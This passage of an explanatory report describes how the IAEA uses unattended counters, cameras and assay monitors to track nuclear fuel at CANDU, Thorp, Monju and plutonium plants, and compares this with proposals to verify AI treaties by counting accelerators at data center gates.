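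Such a system could reveal some things that two bundle counts cannot. Fresh fuel changes the flux around its channel, so an undeclared refuelling might show up in the core readings even if someone hid the push from the radiation detectors. The machine's recorded position could also help an inspector decide whether a peak came from a push or from the machine coming down to its trolley. But the flux would not help with Thursday's two missing bundles if they disappeared after a declared refuelling, because the reactor behaves the same way wherever its discharged fuel goes.

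The main difficulty is authentication, because the signals come from the operator's instruments and are sent to the IAEA from the state it is checking. Whitlock and Trask suggest two defences. One is to test the signals against each other, because flux, temperature, pressure and machine movements are related in complex ways that would be hard to imitate. The other is to add a changing signature to each raw signal at its source, so that the IAEA can confirm where and when the data originated and detect a replayed recording.

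Both would make deception harder, but neither is sufficient. Power stations train their staff on simulators that produce consistent readings for a whole plant, so an operator could use one as a good starting point for a forgery. The operator might also need to alter only a few signals, such as the position of a fuelling machine during one journey. Like authentication at Darlington, the signature cannot reveal interference with the sensor itself. The IAEA would need its own sealed equipment close to the sensors, and the operator would have to accept it on systems that run the reactor.

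Whitlock and Trask presented a concept and reported no trial of it. They thought the existing practice of tracking fuel into and out of the core was adequate for CANDU reactors, and proposed a CANDU station mainly as a place to develop the method. They saw a greater need for it at molten-salt reactors, where the fuel is a liquid, and at pebble-bed reactors, where it is a large number of small balls. Neither type has fuel bundles for inspectors to count.

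## Fuel-flow monitors that also record direction, identity or quantity

Even if the counts at the core and the port match, different objects may have passed the two points, or some may no longer have contained their plutonium. To check, inspectors have to identify each item by linking it to one entry in the operator's books, or measure how much nuclear material it contains.

Suppose a store's records list ten containers, each holding 4 kg of plutonium, and a counter at the door registers ten. If somebody has swapped container 7 for an undeclared one, the count is still right, but a camera that records each container's identification number will reveal the swap. If container 7 is there but half empty, the count and the identification number are both right, and only measuring the plutonium will reveal that 2 kg is missing. Measurement can't replace identification, because two containers with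 equal contents give the same reading.

CANDU stations can rely heavily on counting because their fuel bundles are similar and each contains only about 74 g of plutonium. Reprocessing plants, fast reactors and plutonium fuel plants handle items that contain far more plutonium. From the late 1980s, engineers installed monitors at these facilities that could record the direction an item moved, its identity or the quantity of nuclear material in it, as well as counting it.

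### Direction and identity at Thorp

Thorp, a plant at Sellafield in England, dissolved spent fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. The fuel arrived in transport casks. Workers unloaded it in one pool and moved it under water through a channel to the main storage pool. *Unattended System for Monitoring Storage Cask Movement at the Thorp Facility*, by Hosier, Insch and colleagues, describes a monitor in this channel. Euratom designed and installed the monitor with the plant's owner and two American laboratories. The fuel passed it in either bottles, which each held several assemblies from light-water reactors, or skips, which held fuel from gas-cooled reactors.

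The sensors were two underwater ion chambers connected to a GRAND, the same type of electronics unit as at Darlington. As in the CANDU bundle counters, the order in which the sensors responded gave the direction. At Thorp the signal also triggered a video camera. According to Klosterbuer and colleagues, the camera recorded the container's identifier, and the system marked the image with the date, time and direction of travel.

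The identifier reveals an exchange that a count with direction would miss. If container 31 enters the pool on Monday and container 18 leaves on Tuesday, the number of containers in the pool is unchanged. But if the operator's books record container 31 as the one that left, they list the wrong fuel in the pool. Two light-water assemblies contain roughly one significant quantity of plutonium, so a bottle of seven would contain more than three significant quantities.

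An identifier on the outside of a container doesn't show what is inside. A forerunner of the system, described in *Unattended system for monitoring skip movement at the Sellafield Facility* (1989), also stored "fingerprint" information from the radiation detectors. An inspector might compare a container's signal on the way out with the one on the way in. A half-empty container should give a weaker signal, although the signal from a full one also weakens as its fuel ages.

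Triggering the camera by radiation spares inspectors thousands of pictures of an empty channel, but it makes the camera depend on the detectors. If both chambers fail, or if somebody shields the fuel well enough, the camera takes no picture and the record looks as if no fuel had moved. A camera that also took pictures at fixed intervals would reduce this risk.

Klosterbuer and colleagues give the interval between inspectors' visits for Darlington and the Japanese plants, but not for Thorp. Thorp stopped reprocessing in November 2018, but its pool still stores spent fuel from Britain's gas-cooled reactors.

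### Successive monitors at Joyo and Monju

Joyo and Monju are Japanese fast reactors, which run on plutonium-rich fuel and use liquid sodium as coolant. Sodium is opaque, so inspectors can't see which assemblies are in the core or the sodium-filled storage tank. They have to work out the contents from what goes in and comes out.

In March 1994, the Joyo and Monju reactors each had five monitoring systems, dating from 1991 at Joyo and 1992 at Monju. Helium-3 and boron-10 readily absorb neutrons and release charged particles that electronics can count. Sodium iodide gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits it.

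| Place on the fuel's path | Sensors at Joyo | Sensors at Monju | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-fuel store | Helium-3 | Helium-3 | 20 seconds |
| Between the stores and the core | Helium-3 and sodium iodide | Helium-3 and ion chambers | 60 seconds |
| Entrance to spent-fuel storage | Boron-10 and two ion chambers | Boron-10 and two ion chambers | 5 seconds |

At Monju, a fresh assembly passed the entrance gate monitor as it left its store. A transfer machine with its own monitors then carried it to the sodium tank and later to the core. A spent assembly went back the same way, through a cleaning station and past the exit gate monitor into the pond. *Safeguards in the prototype fast breeder reactor MONJU* (1994) explains that the exit monitor also determined the direction of travel.

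With several monitors along a path, inspectors can narrow down where an assembly went missing. If the entrance monitor registers an assembly at 9:00 and the transfer machine's monitor registers nothing that day, inspectors can concentrate on the short route between them. Comparing totals from the two ends of the path would show only that one assembly was missing somewhere along it.

The monitors also distinguished types of assembly. Durst, Therios and colleagues (2007), in *Advanced Safeguards Approaches For New Fast Reactors*, list four that inspectors told apart by their neutron and gamma radiation: fresh plutonium fuel, spent fuel, blanket assemblies and dummies. The blanket consists of depleted uranium around the core, some of which turns into plutonium. Dummies contain no nuclear material, and operators use them to test the machinery. In simplified form the signals are:

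| Assembly | Neutrons | Gamma rays |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | None | None |
| Unirradiated blanket | Almost none | Weak |
| Fresh plutonium fuel | Many | Moderate |
| Spent fuel | Many | Very strong |

This information could reveal a substitution that particularly concerned Durst and colleagues, in which an operator declares that a dummy is leaving the reactor building but sends out a fresh fuel assembly instead. A count of the machine's movements would match the declaration, but a neutron detector should show that the "dummy" contained plutonium. The detector would also expose a dummy going into the core in place of fuel.

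But the categories are less distinct in practice. Durst and colleagues wanted better resolution to distinguish fresh fuel, blanket assemblies and lightly irradiated spent fuel. They are also inconsistent about the entrance monitor. In one passage they say it can detect missing fuel pins, and in another they list it among the stations that cannot measure plutonium accurately. In the second passage they add that inspectors used the stations to count assemblies and confirm their type, which is the safer description of what Monju's monitors achieved.

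Inspectors visited both reactors every 30 days, compared with every 90 days at Darlington. The shorter interval matches the IAEA's one-month timeliness goal for plutonium in fresh fuel. At each visit to Monju, inspectors checked the timing and strength of the radiation spikes against the declared fuel movements.

As late as 2005, inspectors had the laborious task of copying data from separate stations and matching the records largely by hand. If an inspector accidentally left a write-protected disk in a recorder while copying data, the recorder might store nothing until the next visit, even if all the duplicate detectors were working.

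Monju had a sodium leak and fire in 1995. The inspections continued while the reactor was idle, because the plutonium was still there. Dalton (2022), in *Fuel Removal Completed On Schedule At Monju Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, reports that Japan decided in 2016 to close the reactor permanently and finished moving its fuel to a water-filled pool in October 2022.

The defuelling shows why correct totals from two monitors on the same path need not be equal. World Nuclear News' *Defuelling completed at Japan's Monju reactor* gives 160 assemblies in the sodium tank and 370 in the core at the start. Those in the core went to the tank first and to the pool later, so the transfer machine had to carry each of them twice:

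- through the exit gate: 160 + 370 = 530 assemblies
- on the transfer machine: 160 + 2 × 370 = 900 assembly journeys

Software that assumed the two monitors' totals should match would have reported 370 missing assemblies, so it must also account for the route the assemblies take. Joyo, the smaller reactor, stopped in 2007 after an experimental device damaged equipment inside the vessel, and Japan's nuclear regulator cleared it for a restart in 2023.

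### Measuring plutonium at the fuel plant

Japan built the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility to make fuel for both reactors. According to *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility*, the plant's owner began working with Los Alamos in 1986 on automated measurements there. The plant received plutonium as powder and sent it out as finished assemblies, so counting the items that entered and left would not have shown whether any plutonium had disappeared in between.

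Klosterbuer and colleagues describe helium-3 detectors at the plant's entrance and exit that ran continuously and measured the plutonium in whatever passed. Other instruments stood along the production line, and some had cameras that recorded each sample's identifier. Most took one reading a minute. Inspectors collected the data every 30 days from computers in sealed cabinets.

The detectors used neutron coincidence counting. Some plutonium isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release two or more neutrons at almost the same moment. Other reactions in the material release neutrons singly. The electronics count how often neutrons arrive close together and subtract the number expected by chance. What remains is proportional to the effective mass of plutonium-240, *m*₂₄₀eff, which includes two other isotopes that split in the same way:

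*m*₂₄₀eff = 2.52 *m*₂₃₈ + *m*₂₄₀ + 1.68 *m*₂₄₂

To get the total plutonium, an inspector divides this by the same sum with each isotope's share of the plutonium in place of its mass. Suppose the shares of plutonium-238, 240 and 242 are 1, 25 and 5 percent, and the instrument gives an effective mass of 1.80 kg:

1.80 ÷ (2.52 × 0.01 + 0.25 + 1.68 × 0.05) = 1.80 ÷ 0.359 ≈ 5.0 kg

If the share of plutonium-240 is really 30 percent, the divisor is 0.409 and the container holds only 4.4 kg. An operator who declared the wrong composition could hide the loss of 0.6 kg without changing the neutron reading. Inspectors therefore need to check the isotopic composition independently, for example by measuring the energies of the gamma rays.

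Small losses are harder to find. Durst and colleagues put the accuracy of earlier measurements on fresh fast-reactor fuel at about 4 percent, which is 200 g in an item that contains 5 kg. Somebody who removed 3 percent, or 150 g, from each item would have a significant quantity after 54 items, and no single reading would look alarming. If the errors are random and independent, the average over 54 items is accurate to about

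4% ÷ √54 ≈ 0.5%

and a 3 percent shortfall would stand out clearly. Averaging does not help if the instrument itself reads 3 percent too high, so inspectors have to check its calibration regularly.

A monitoring system also has to match each measurement to the right item. For a Siemens fuel plant, Los Alamos planned to combine the neutron readings with sensors that recorded the position and identifier of each tray of fuel pins. If the two computers' clocks disagreed, as clocks did at Darlington, the software could assign one tray's plutonium to the next tray, and the total would still be correct.

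An inspector doesn't have to repeat the measurement at every later step. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA had most likely verified the plutonium in Monju's fresh fuel at the fuel plant. At the reactor it could then simply count the assemblies, as long as seals and cameras preserved continuity of knowledge. Monju has since closed, so Joyo is the only one of the plant's two original customers that might still need fuel.

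A later system at a Sellafield plutonium store combines all three functions. Richir, Dechamp and Buchet describe a single unattended instrument that weighs and identifies every container from the production line and measures its gamma rays and neutrons before it enters the store. Scanners watch for people and vehicles at the entrance, and radio tags identify authorised equipment. *Design and use of an unattended measurement and surveillance station* explains that the previous arrangement took a lot of inspectors' time and restricted the operator's access to the store. The inspectors and the operator therefore both had a reason to want the more elaborate system.

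### The number of unattended systems

In March 1994, Klosterbuer and colleagues counted 40 continuously recording systems that were operating or ready for installation. Of these, 28 were radiation monitors, which showed when something had moved and had run for a total of 77 system-years. The other 12 were assay monitors, which measured quantity and had run for a total of 45 system-years. Four of the 12 had not yet been installed at the Siemens plant.

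The list covers systems that Los Alamos had helped to develop and omits the separate bundle counters that most CANDU reactors already had, so its total is not a worldwide figure.

Recent IAEA totals are much larger but cover different equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. It gives no number for unattended radiation monitors, so these figures don't measure growth from the 1994 total.

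The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the availability of the agency's cameras, electronic seals, assay equipment and unattended monitors above 99.9 percent for the year to June 2025. The IAEA calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses, so a failure that lasts an hour counts as much as one that lasts a month. A monitor that runs without interruption but miscounts has perfect availability, so the figure does not supply the missing published error rates for the CANDU counters.

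### Following bundles into dry storage

Once CANDU fuel has moved from the bay into dry containers or concrete silos, inspectors lose most of their ways of checking individual bundles. A silo at Korea's Wolsong station holds nine baskets of 60 bundles each, or 540 in total, which together contain about five significant quantities of plutonium. Nobody can count the bundles or read their serial numbers without opening the silo.

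Korea's national inspectors use three instruments on spent CANDU fuel, each at a different stage, according to Lee, Cha and colleagues in *Instrument Development for Safeguards Implementation on Spent CANDU Fuels in Korea*. The first verifies the spent fuel in the pool, the second reads bundle serial numbers under water, and the third takes a radiation "fingerprint" of fuel in dry storage.

Suppose the declaration for a basket lists 60 serial numbers. If the serial reader finds a number that is not on the list, the operator has loaded the wrong bundle or made a mistake in the records. A dummy stamped with a listed number would pass this check but would not emit the radiation of spent fuel. The serial reader and the radiation verifier therefore need to examine the same bundle before anyone can replace it.

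The fuel then moves to the silo. The IAEA Bulletin (2016) describes a silo entry gamma monitor, which technicians install before a transfer begins. Its detectors follow the loading while cameras record the movements. If the cameras show nine baskets but the monitor registers only eight strong signals, one basket may have been empty or shielded. If the monitor registers a basket coming out again, the inspectors know that the silo holds fewer baskets than were loaded.

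Seals then show whether anybody has opened the silo. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, an inspector can check the contents without unloading them by moving a detector along the height of the silo and comparing the readings with a radiation profile recorded at loading. The whole profile weakens with age. Radiation from caesium-137, for example, falls to about 79 percent of its original strength in ten years. A missing basket would leave a gap at one height, which ageing would not cause.

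A missing bundle is much harder to find this way, because it is one of 60 in its basket and the others may shield its position from the detector. The profile is better suited to confirming that a sealed load is still in place than to recounting it. Lee and colleagues report that the Korean instruments performed well in field tests and went into use, but they give no error rates, so it is unclear how small a change the fingerprint instrument can detect.

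More recently, the IAEA has used lasers to check the containers themselves. According to its 2025 report, inspectors used a laser-mapping system to verify dry-storage casks in Canada in 2024, and tests continued in Romania. The map can show whether a container's surface has changed since an earlier visit, but it gives no information about the fuel inside. By the end of that year, the IAEA also had laser curtains at five facilities in four countries. These detect anything that enters a defined storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask in it. The report gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either system.

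Canada's programme to rely more on such equipment was still incomplete in mid-2025. The IAEA had authorised deep-learning software for reviewing camera images at seven Canadian facilities and finished installing cameras at one site. It had also settled the equipment specifications for one of three dry-storage facilities. Discussions continued about installation at the other two and who would pay for it.

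## Proposals to monitor accelerators at data center entrances

Several researchers have proposed that countries account for accelerators much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, although accelerators emit no identifying radiation and look like any other computer equipment from a distance. The accelerators would stay in declared data centers. Inspectors would check that nobody had moved any to a secret data center or brought in unrecorded ones.

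### An account of every accelerator

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described an early version of this idea, a hypothetical treaty under which states would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge accelerator to an international organisation. Accelerators of data center quality would be allowed only in factories, data centers, stores and facilities that destroy old chips, or briefly in transit between them. Baker used the scheme to show that inspectors could verify such a treaty mainly with methods that had already worked in nuclear arms control, but he did not recommend adopting it.

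Baker proposes continuous portal monitoring at chip factories to check for undeclared accelerators leaving and undeclared chip-making machines entering. He also suggests installing instruments on the machines to record how much they produce, which is the closest thing in his scheme to an automatic counter.

At the data centers, people count the accelerators. To check for missing ones, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the declared list, and the operator must show them those accelerators. To find undeclared ones, they count what is in the server rooms and search the rooms that supposedly hold none. Other inspectors watch the exits during the search so that nobody can move accelerators out of a room before the inspectors reach it. Cameras monitor the data centers between visits.

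An operator asked about a missing accelerator could claim to have shipped it the day before. Baker therefore suggests requiring data centers to keep each accelerator for a minimum time.

He also gives a formula for the size of the random sample. If *M* accelerators out of *N* are missing, and inspectors want to discover this with probability *p*, the number they have to ask for is about

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

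Suppose a data center declares 20,000 accelerators and the operator has secretly removed 1,000. Inspectors need a random sample of 45 for a 90 percent chance of asking to see at least one of the missing accelerators. If the operator has removed only 16, they need a sample of about 2,900. Detecting a small diversion therefore requires checking many more accelerators, which is one reason to also record what goes through the door.

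Baker tentatively considers the scheme highly reliable, because anyone hiding many accelerators would have to get past at least five layers of detection. As evidence, he looked at three families of nuclear agreements and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each. But he writes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track, because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. Accelerators don't have either advantage. The historical record is therefore good evidence that states can run a demanding inspection system, but much weaker evidence that such a system would find a missing accelerator.

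### Guarded doors with a high rating

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) extended the idea of portal monitoring to the data center itself. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that powerful AI will probably kill everyone if developers build it under current conditions.

Under their proposal, everything that enters or leaves a data center goes through portals that the parties to an agreement monitor jointly. They think that the fences and cameras data centers already have are probably good enough, provided that both sides have access to them. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside, aimed at the accelerators, to see whether anybody removes, adds or alters one. Scher and Thiergart rate each measure for feasibility and estimate how long it would take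 to design and put into practice:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Central register of accelerators, their owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors count accelerators and check identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored perimeter and portals | High | Under 2 years |
| Accelerators that reveal their location by how fast they answer distant servers | High | 2 to 4 years |

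A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. It also assumes that governments around the world want the measure as badly as the United States wanted security after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call these assumptions "very optimistic", describe the ratings as quick estimates, and have low confidence in most of them. The only earlier work they cite for the portals is an annex to START, the 1991 treaty that limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The rating is therefore an informed opinion about technology, unsupported by any trial at a data center.

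According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, inspectors could start counting accelerators and setting up cameras almost immediately with current technology. This is plausible, since both require only access. But someone still has to get a count from the pictures a door camera takes. One common type of server holds eight accelerators, and a picture of a closed crate doesn't show whether the server inside has all eight or none. The cameras at CANDU stations have the same limitation.

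Identifiers would help, but Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined cheater, who could put a copied number on a substitute. They prefer a secret key inside the chip, or a physical property of the chip that nobody can reproduce. Many accelerators already have some version of this, but nobody knows how well it would resist a state that has physical possession of the chip.

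They also suggest checking the count independently by comparing the electricity a data center uses with what its declared accelerators should need. They put the demand of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site with 10,000 of them should need about 13 megawatts. If it draws 20, it could be running more than 5,000 undeclared H100s. The comparison is difficult when a site mixes old and new accelerators or also runs ordinary computers. It also cannot detect accelerators that are switched off, and a low reading could mean that some are missing or just idle.

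Monitoring the entrances of only the largest data centers might not be enough, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites, such as those with 5,000 accelerators. To keep the number of entrances manageable, they suggest moving accelerators into fewer buildings. For the same reason, the IAEA advises reactor designers to leave as few openings as possible around nuclear material.

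### A draft treaty with notice of every transfer

A year later MIRI published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI far more capable than people. The coalition would have a technical body with its own inspectors.

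The draft covers any connected group of accelerators with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries have 120 days to bring all such groups into declared facilities and submit a register of them, with types, quantities and serial numbers. They must then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any accelerators, they must give at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and they must let inspectors watch the move. A broken accelerator counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction, so an operator can't hide working accelerators by declaring them scrap.

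The register serves the same purpose as a reactor operator's declaration, and inspectors learn from the notices what to expect at the door. Suppose a facility lists 20,000 accelerators in January and then gives notice of 512 arriving and 64 leaving. The April register should list 20,448. If inspectors count only 20,384, they know that another 64 have gone. But without a record from the door, they don't know which day in the past three months to ask about.

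Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA to show that such monitoring is possible. The agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with cameras, seals and 400 radiation and other sensors. This is good evidence that one agency can run a great deal of equipment in plants it does not own, but not that a sensor at a door could distinguish an accelerator from a network switch.

Scher and colleagues take up this problem in the draft's commentary on chip factories, where they concede that it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip does and how powerful it is. They also write that present-day accelerators are identifiable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An engineer could check for these features in a laboratory, but a guard at a data center entrance could not do so by looking at a sealed crate.

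Even perfect monitoring at declared data centers would miss undeclared ones, just as the IAEA could not account for domestically made fuel at KANUPP. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The draft's threshold is only 16, so the treaty would also depend on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

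### An inventory that nobody can demand

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, started from the IAEA's methods instead of from a treaty. She looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She assessed how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready.

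One of the tools is the physical inventory listing, a complete itemised list of the nuclear material at a facility. In Krawec's AI version, a developer or data center operator lists all the hardware on a site, including accelerators, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She rates the feasibility of this as currently low because no central body has the power to demand such a list. She rates the feasibility of a public database of news, patents and shipping data as high, which researchers could build without anybody's permission.

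Krawec gives an inventory a low rating, while Scher and Thiergart give a very similar register a high one. They disagree very little about the technology. The ratings differ largely because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are already determined to act, while Krawec asks what somebody could do under current political conditions. Anyone who quotes either rating should therefore state its political assumptions.

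An inventory is also only a declaration, so inspectors would have to check it. Krawec's general advice is to compare voluntary disclosures with open sources and with third-party measurements or inspections.

For other approaches to verifying AI, Krawec cites a 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and others on six layers of verification. Her examples are tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and cryptographic signatures that authenticate data. Her references also include a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and Reuel, *Verification for International AI Governance*.

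None of these schemes puts an automatic counter at the door of a data center. Baker comes closest to the idea behind the CANDU counters when he mentions, in his survey of nuclear methods, that IAEA inspectors install unattended item counters and radiation detectors, especially where it is unsafe for people to work. He does not name CANDU reactors there, and for data centers he relies on cameras and visiting inspectors. The proposals use missile factories as the precedent for their portals.

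### The gate at Votkinsk

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of land-based missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

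The inspectors stayed outside the factory. Baker explains that this kind of monitoring begins with the perimeter. A fence with sensors, or cameras with motion detectors, showed whether anything had left by an unofficial route. The rules banned open underground passages out of the site, and inspectors could examine blocked ones. The inspectors had their own power supply. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile could leave only through a few designated exits, and the factory had to announce each such departure in advance.

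Inspectors at the exit could ignore any object too small to contain a banned missile. They looked at larger objects, measured their length and weighed them, and could use an X-ray scanner if they were still unsure.

The Americans needed the scanner because the treaty still allowed the Votkinsk factory to make another missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Both missiles travelled in closed canisters, and an X-ray image could show which one was inside without opening the canister. But an image clear enough to tell them apart might also reveal design details of the SS-25, so the limits on what the Americans could scan were important. In March 1990, during a disagreement over how the scanner should operate, Soviet officials sent missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans X-ray them.

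In several ways this is closer to counting accelerators than the CANDU counters are. A spent fuel bundle emits so much radiation that a detector can register it through the wall of a machine. Neither a missile in a canister nor an accelerator in a crate emits such a strong signal, so inspectors have to examine a closed package and distinguish the item they care about from legitimate ones that look similar. Looking inside would work best, but it is also the method that the owner has most reason to refuse. Nvidia's customers might object to an X-ray of a new server for the same reason that the Soviet Union objected to one of an SS-25.

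The comparison is limited because accelerators are much smaller than missiles. Ignoring small objects is very useful at a missile factory because it excludes every employee and nearly every car. An accelerator card fits in a backpack, so monitors at a data center would have to check far more of what goes through the gate, or accept that people could carry out a few accelerators at a time.

The count would also serve a different purpose. No SS-20s were expected to leave Votkinsk, and a single one would have been a violation, so the gate worked like a yes/no monitor at a CANDU reactor's auxiliary port. Accelerators legitimately enter and leave a data center all the time, as new ones arrive and faulty ones go back for repair. Inspectors would need an accurate count in each direction to compare with a declaration, as they do at the spent-fuel port.

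Staffing is another difficulty. By Baker's count, the two countries monitored only three missile factories in this way, with thirty people at each. He cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, though he expects far fewer to contain cutting-edge accelerators. Thirty monitors at every large data center would mean 3,000 to 30,000 people, and a tenth as many sites would still require up to 3,000. Similar demands on staff led the IAEA to use unattended counters at CANDU reactors.

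### Secrecy, cost and authority

Companies and governments would have good reasons to object to inspectors at their data centers. Inspectors might steal software or sabotage equipment. Even if they only counted accelerators, the count would reveal how fast a company is expanding, which its competitors would like to know. For a military data center, the same information could be a state secret.

Baker replies that states have accepted worse. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Inspectors under nuclear treaties usually travelled with escorts, and the host could check their equipment. Krawec proposes that operators file hardware inventories confidentially, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive facilities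 use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. An unattended counter at the door would suit that arrangement because it needs no access to the server rooms or to any software.

These replies are reasonable, but states do not always accept a promise of confidentiality. Pakistan refused to let surveillance film from KANUPP go to Vienna, although the IAEA was already required to keep what it learned confidential. The nuclear precedents also come from governments that greatly feared each other's weapons. Baker himself expected in 2023 that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority.

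He estimates that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 accelerators a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a serious violation. That is of a similar order to the number of items the IAEA examines, which he puts at about 140,000 a year. To be cautious, he assumes a world stock of 2.5 billion accelerators, far more than exist. But he also assumes that a serious violation takes at least 10,000 of them. For a group of 16, the smallest that the MIRI draft covers, the same formula gives about 360 million inspections a year. Inspectors therefore cannot enforce so low a threshold by random sampling alone, though missing one such group would not be a disaster, because 16 H100s would need two years for a training run that the draft prohibits.

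The lack of authority is the hardest objection to answer, because better equipment cannot remove it. The IAEA can put a counter in a CANDU station because the state has signed an agreement that allows it. No international regulatory body for AI existed when Krawec wrote in 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose article came out of a research event in April 2026, treat an AI treaty as hypothetical. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty but acknowledge that the political will for it is missing. As of mid-2026, no treaty backed the proposals for counting accelerators at data centers.

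The proposers mostly answer that governments should start small. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. International inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency measures that build confidence. They also consider starting with the largest data centers. Those with more than 100,000 H100s would be brought in within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty days. However, they warn that a gradual start gives states more time to hide accelerators.

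Somebody would also have to employ the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with many members, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47 percent of cases, and such institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other. They conclude that a treaty with many members needs a new inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and visits sites when something looks wrong. Their proposed monitoring uses data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and does not include counting accelerators at data center entrances.

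They want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically, because in the past states have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful ally. They also expect recruitment to be difficult, since an inspector at the IAEA or its chemical weapons counterpart earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap is a serious problem for inspections that require judging what an AI system can do. Counting boxes at a gate needs much less expertise and might be partly automated.

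## A worked design for counting accelerators at a data center gate

None of the proposals for monitoring data centers reports a trial of a counter at the gate. The calculations here therefore use an imaginary site, with these assumptions:

- The site holds 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, which makes 1,389 racks.
- Each year 5 percent of the accelerators leave for repair or disposal, and the same number arrive to replace them.
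- Accelerators cross the gate one at a time, except when the operator fills or refits the whole site.
- The counter misses 0.1 percent of crossings at random. No measurement supports this figure.

The rack size is realistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its cost model of a one-gigawatt data center on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system with 72 accelerators.

### How many accelerators would cross the gate

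Five percent of 100,000 accelerators is 5,000 a year, so about 96 leave each week and 96 arrive, which makes about 27 crossings a day. If each check took ten minutes, one person could do a day's checks in under five hours. The routine traffic is similar in size to that of one CANDU reactor, which discharges 55 to 65 bundles a week.

The 5 percent is a guess within a wide range. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* (Tom's Hardware) gives an annual failure rate of about 9 percent, calculated from 54 days in which Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That calculation counts each of 220 interruptions as a failed accelerator.

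A longer record comes from Titan, an older American supercomputer. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its accelerators over nearly seven years, during which 4,220 had at least one serious failure. That is about 3 percent a year if all of them ran for the whole period.

| Basis of the rate | Share per year | Leaving per week from a site of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements at the supercomputing centre | 0.45% | 9 |
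| First failures on Titan | About 3% | About 60 |
| Assumption used here | 5% | 96 |
| Interruptions in Meta's training run | About 9% | About 170 |

Only the lowest of the three published figures counts accelerators that operators replaced. Replacement figures can also include other hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports eight hardware failures in a year in a cluster of 128 second-hand accelerators, or 6.25 percent, but its category of replaced devices also includes processors and network cards.

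Interruptions are far more common than replacements. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta's training has a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or 560 a week. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. But many of these failures don't require any hardware to pass through the gate. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and cites a study of 256 accelerators in which a restart resolved 73 percent.

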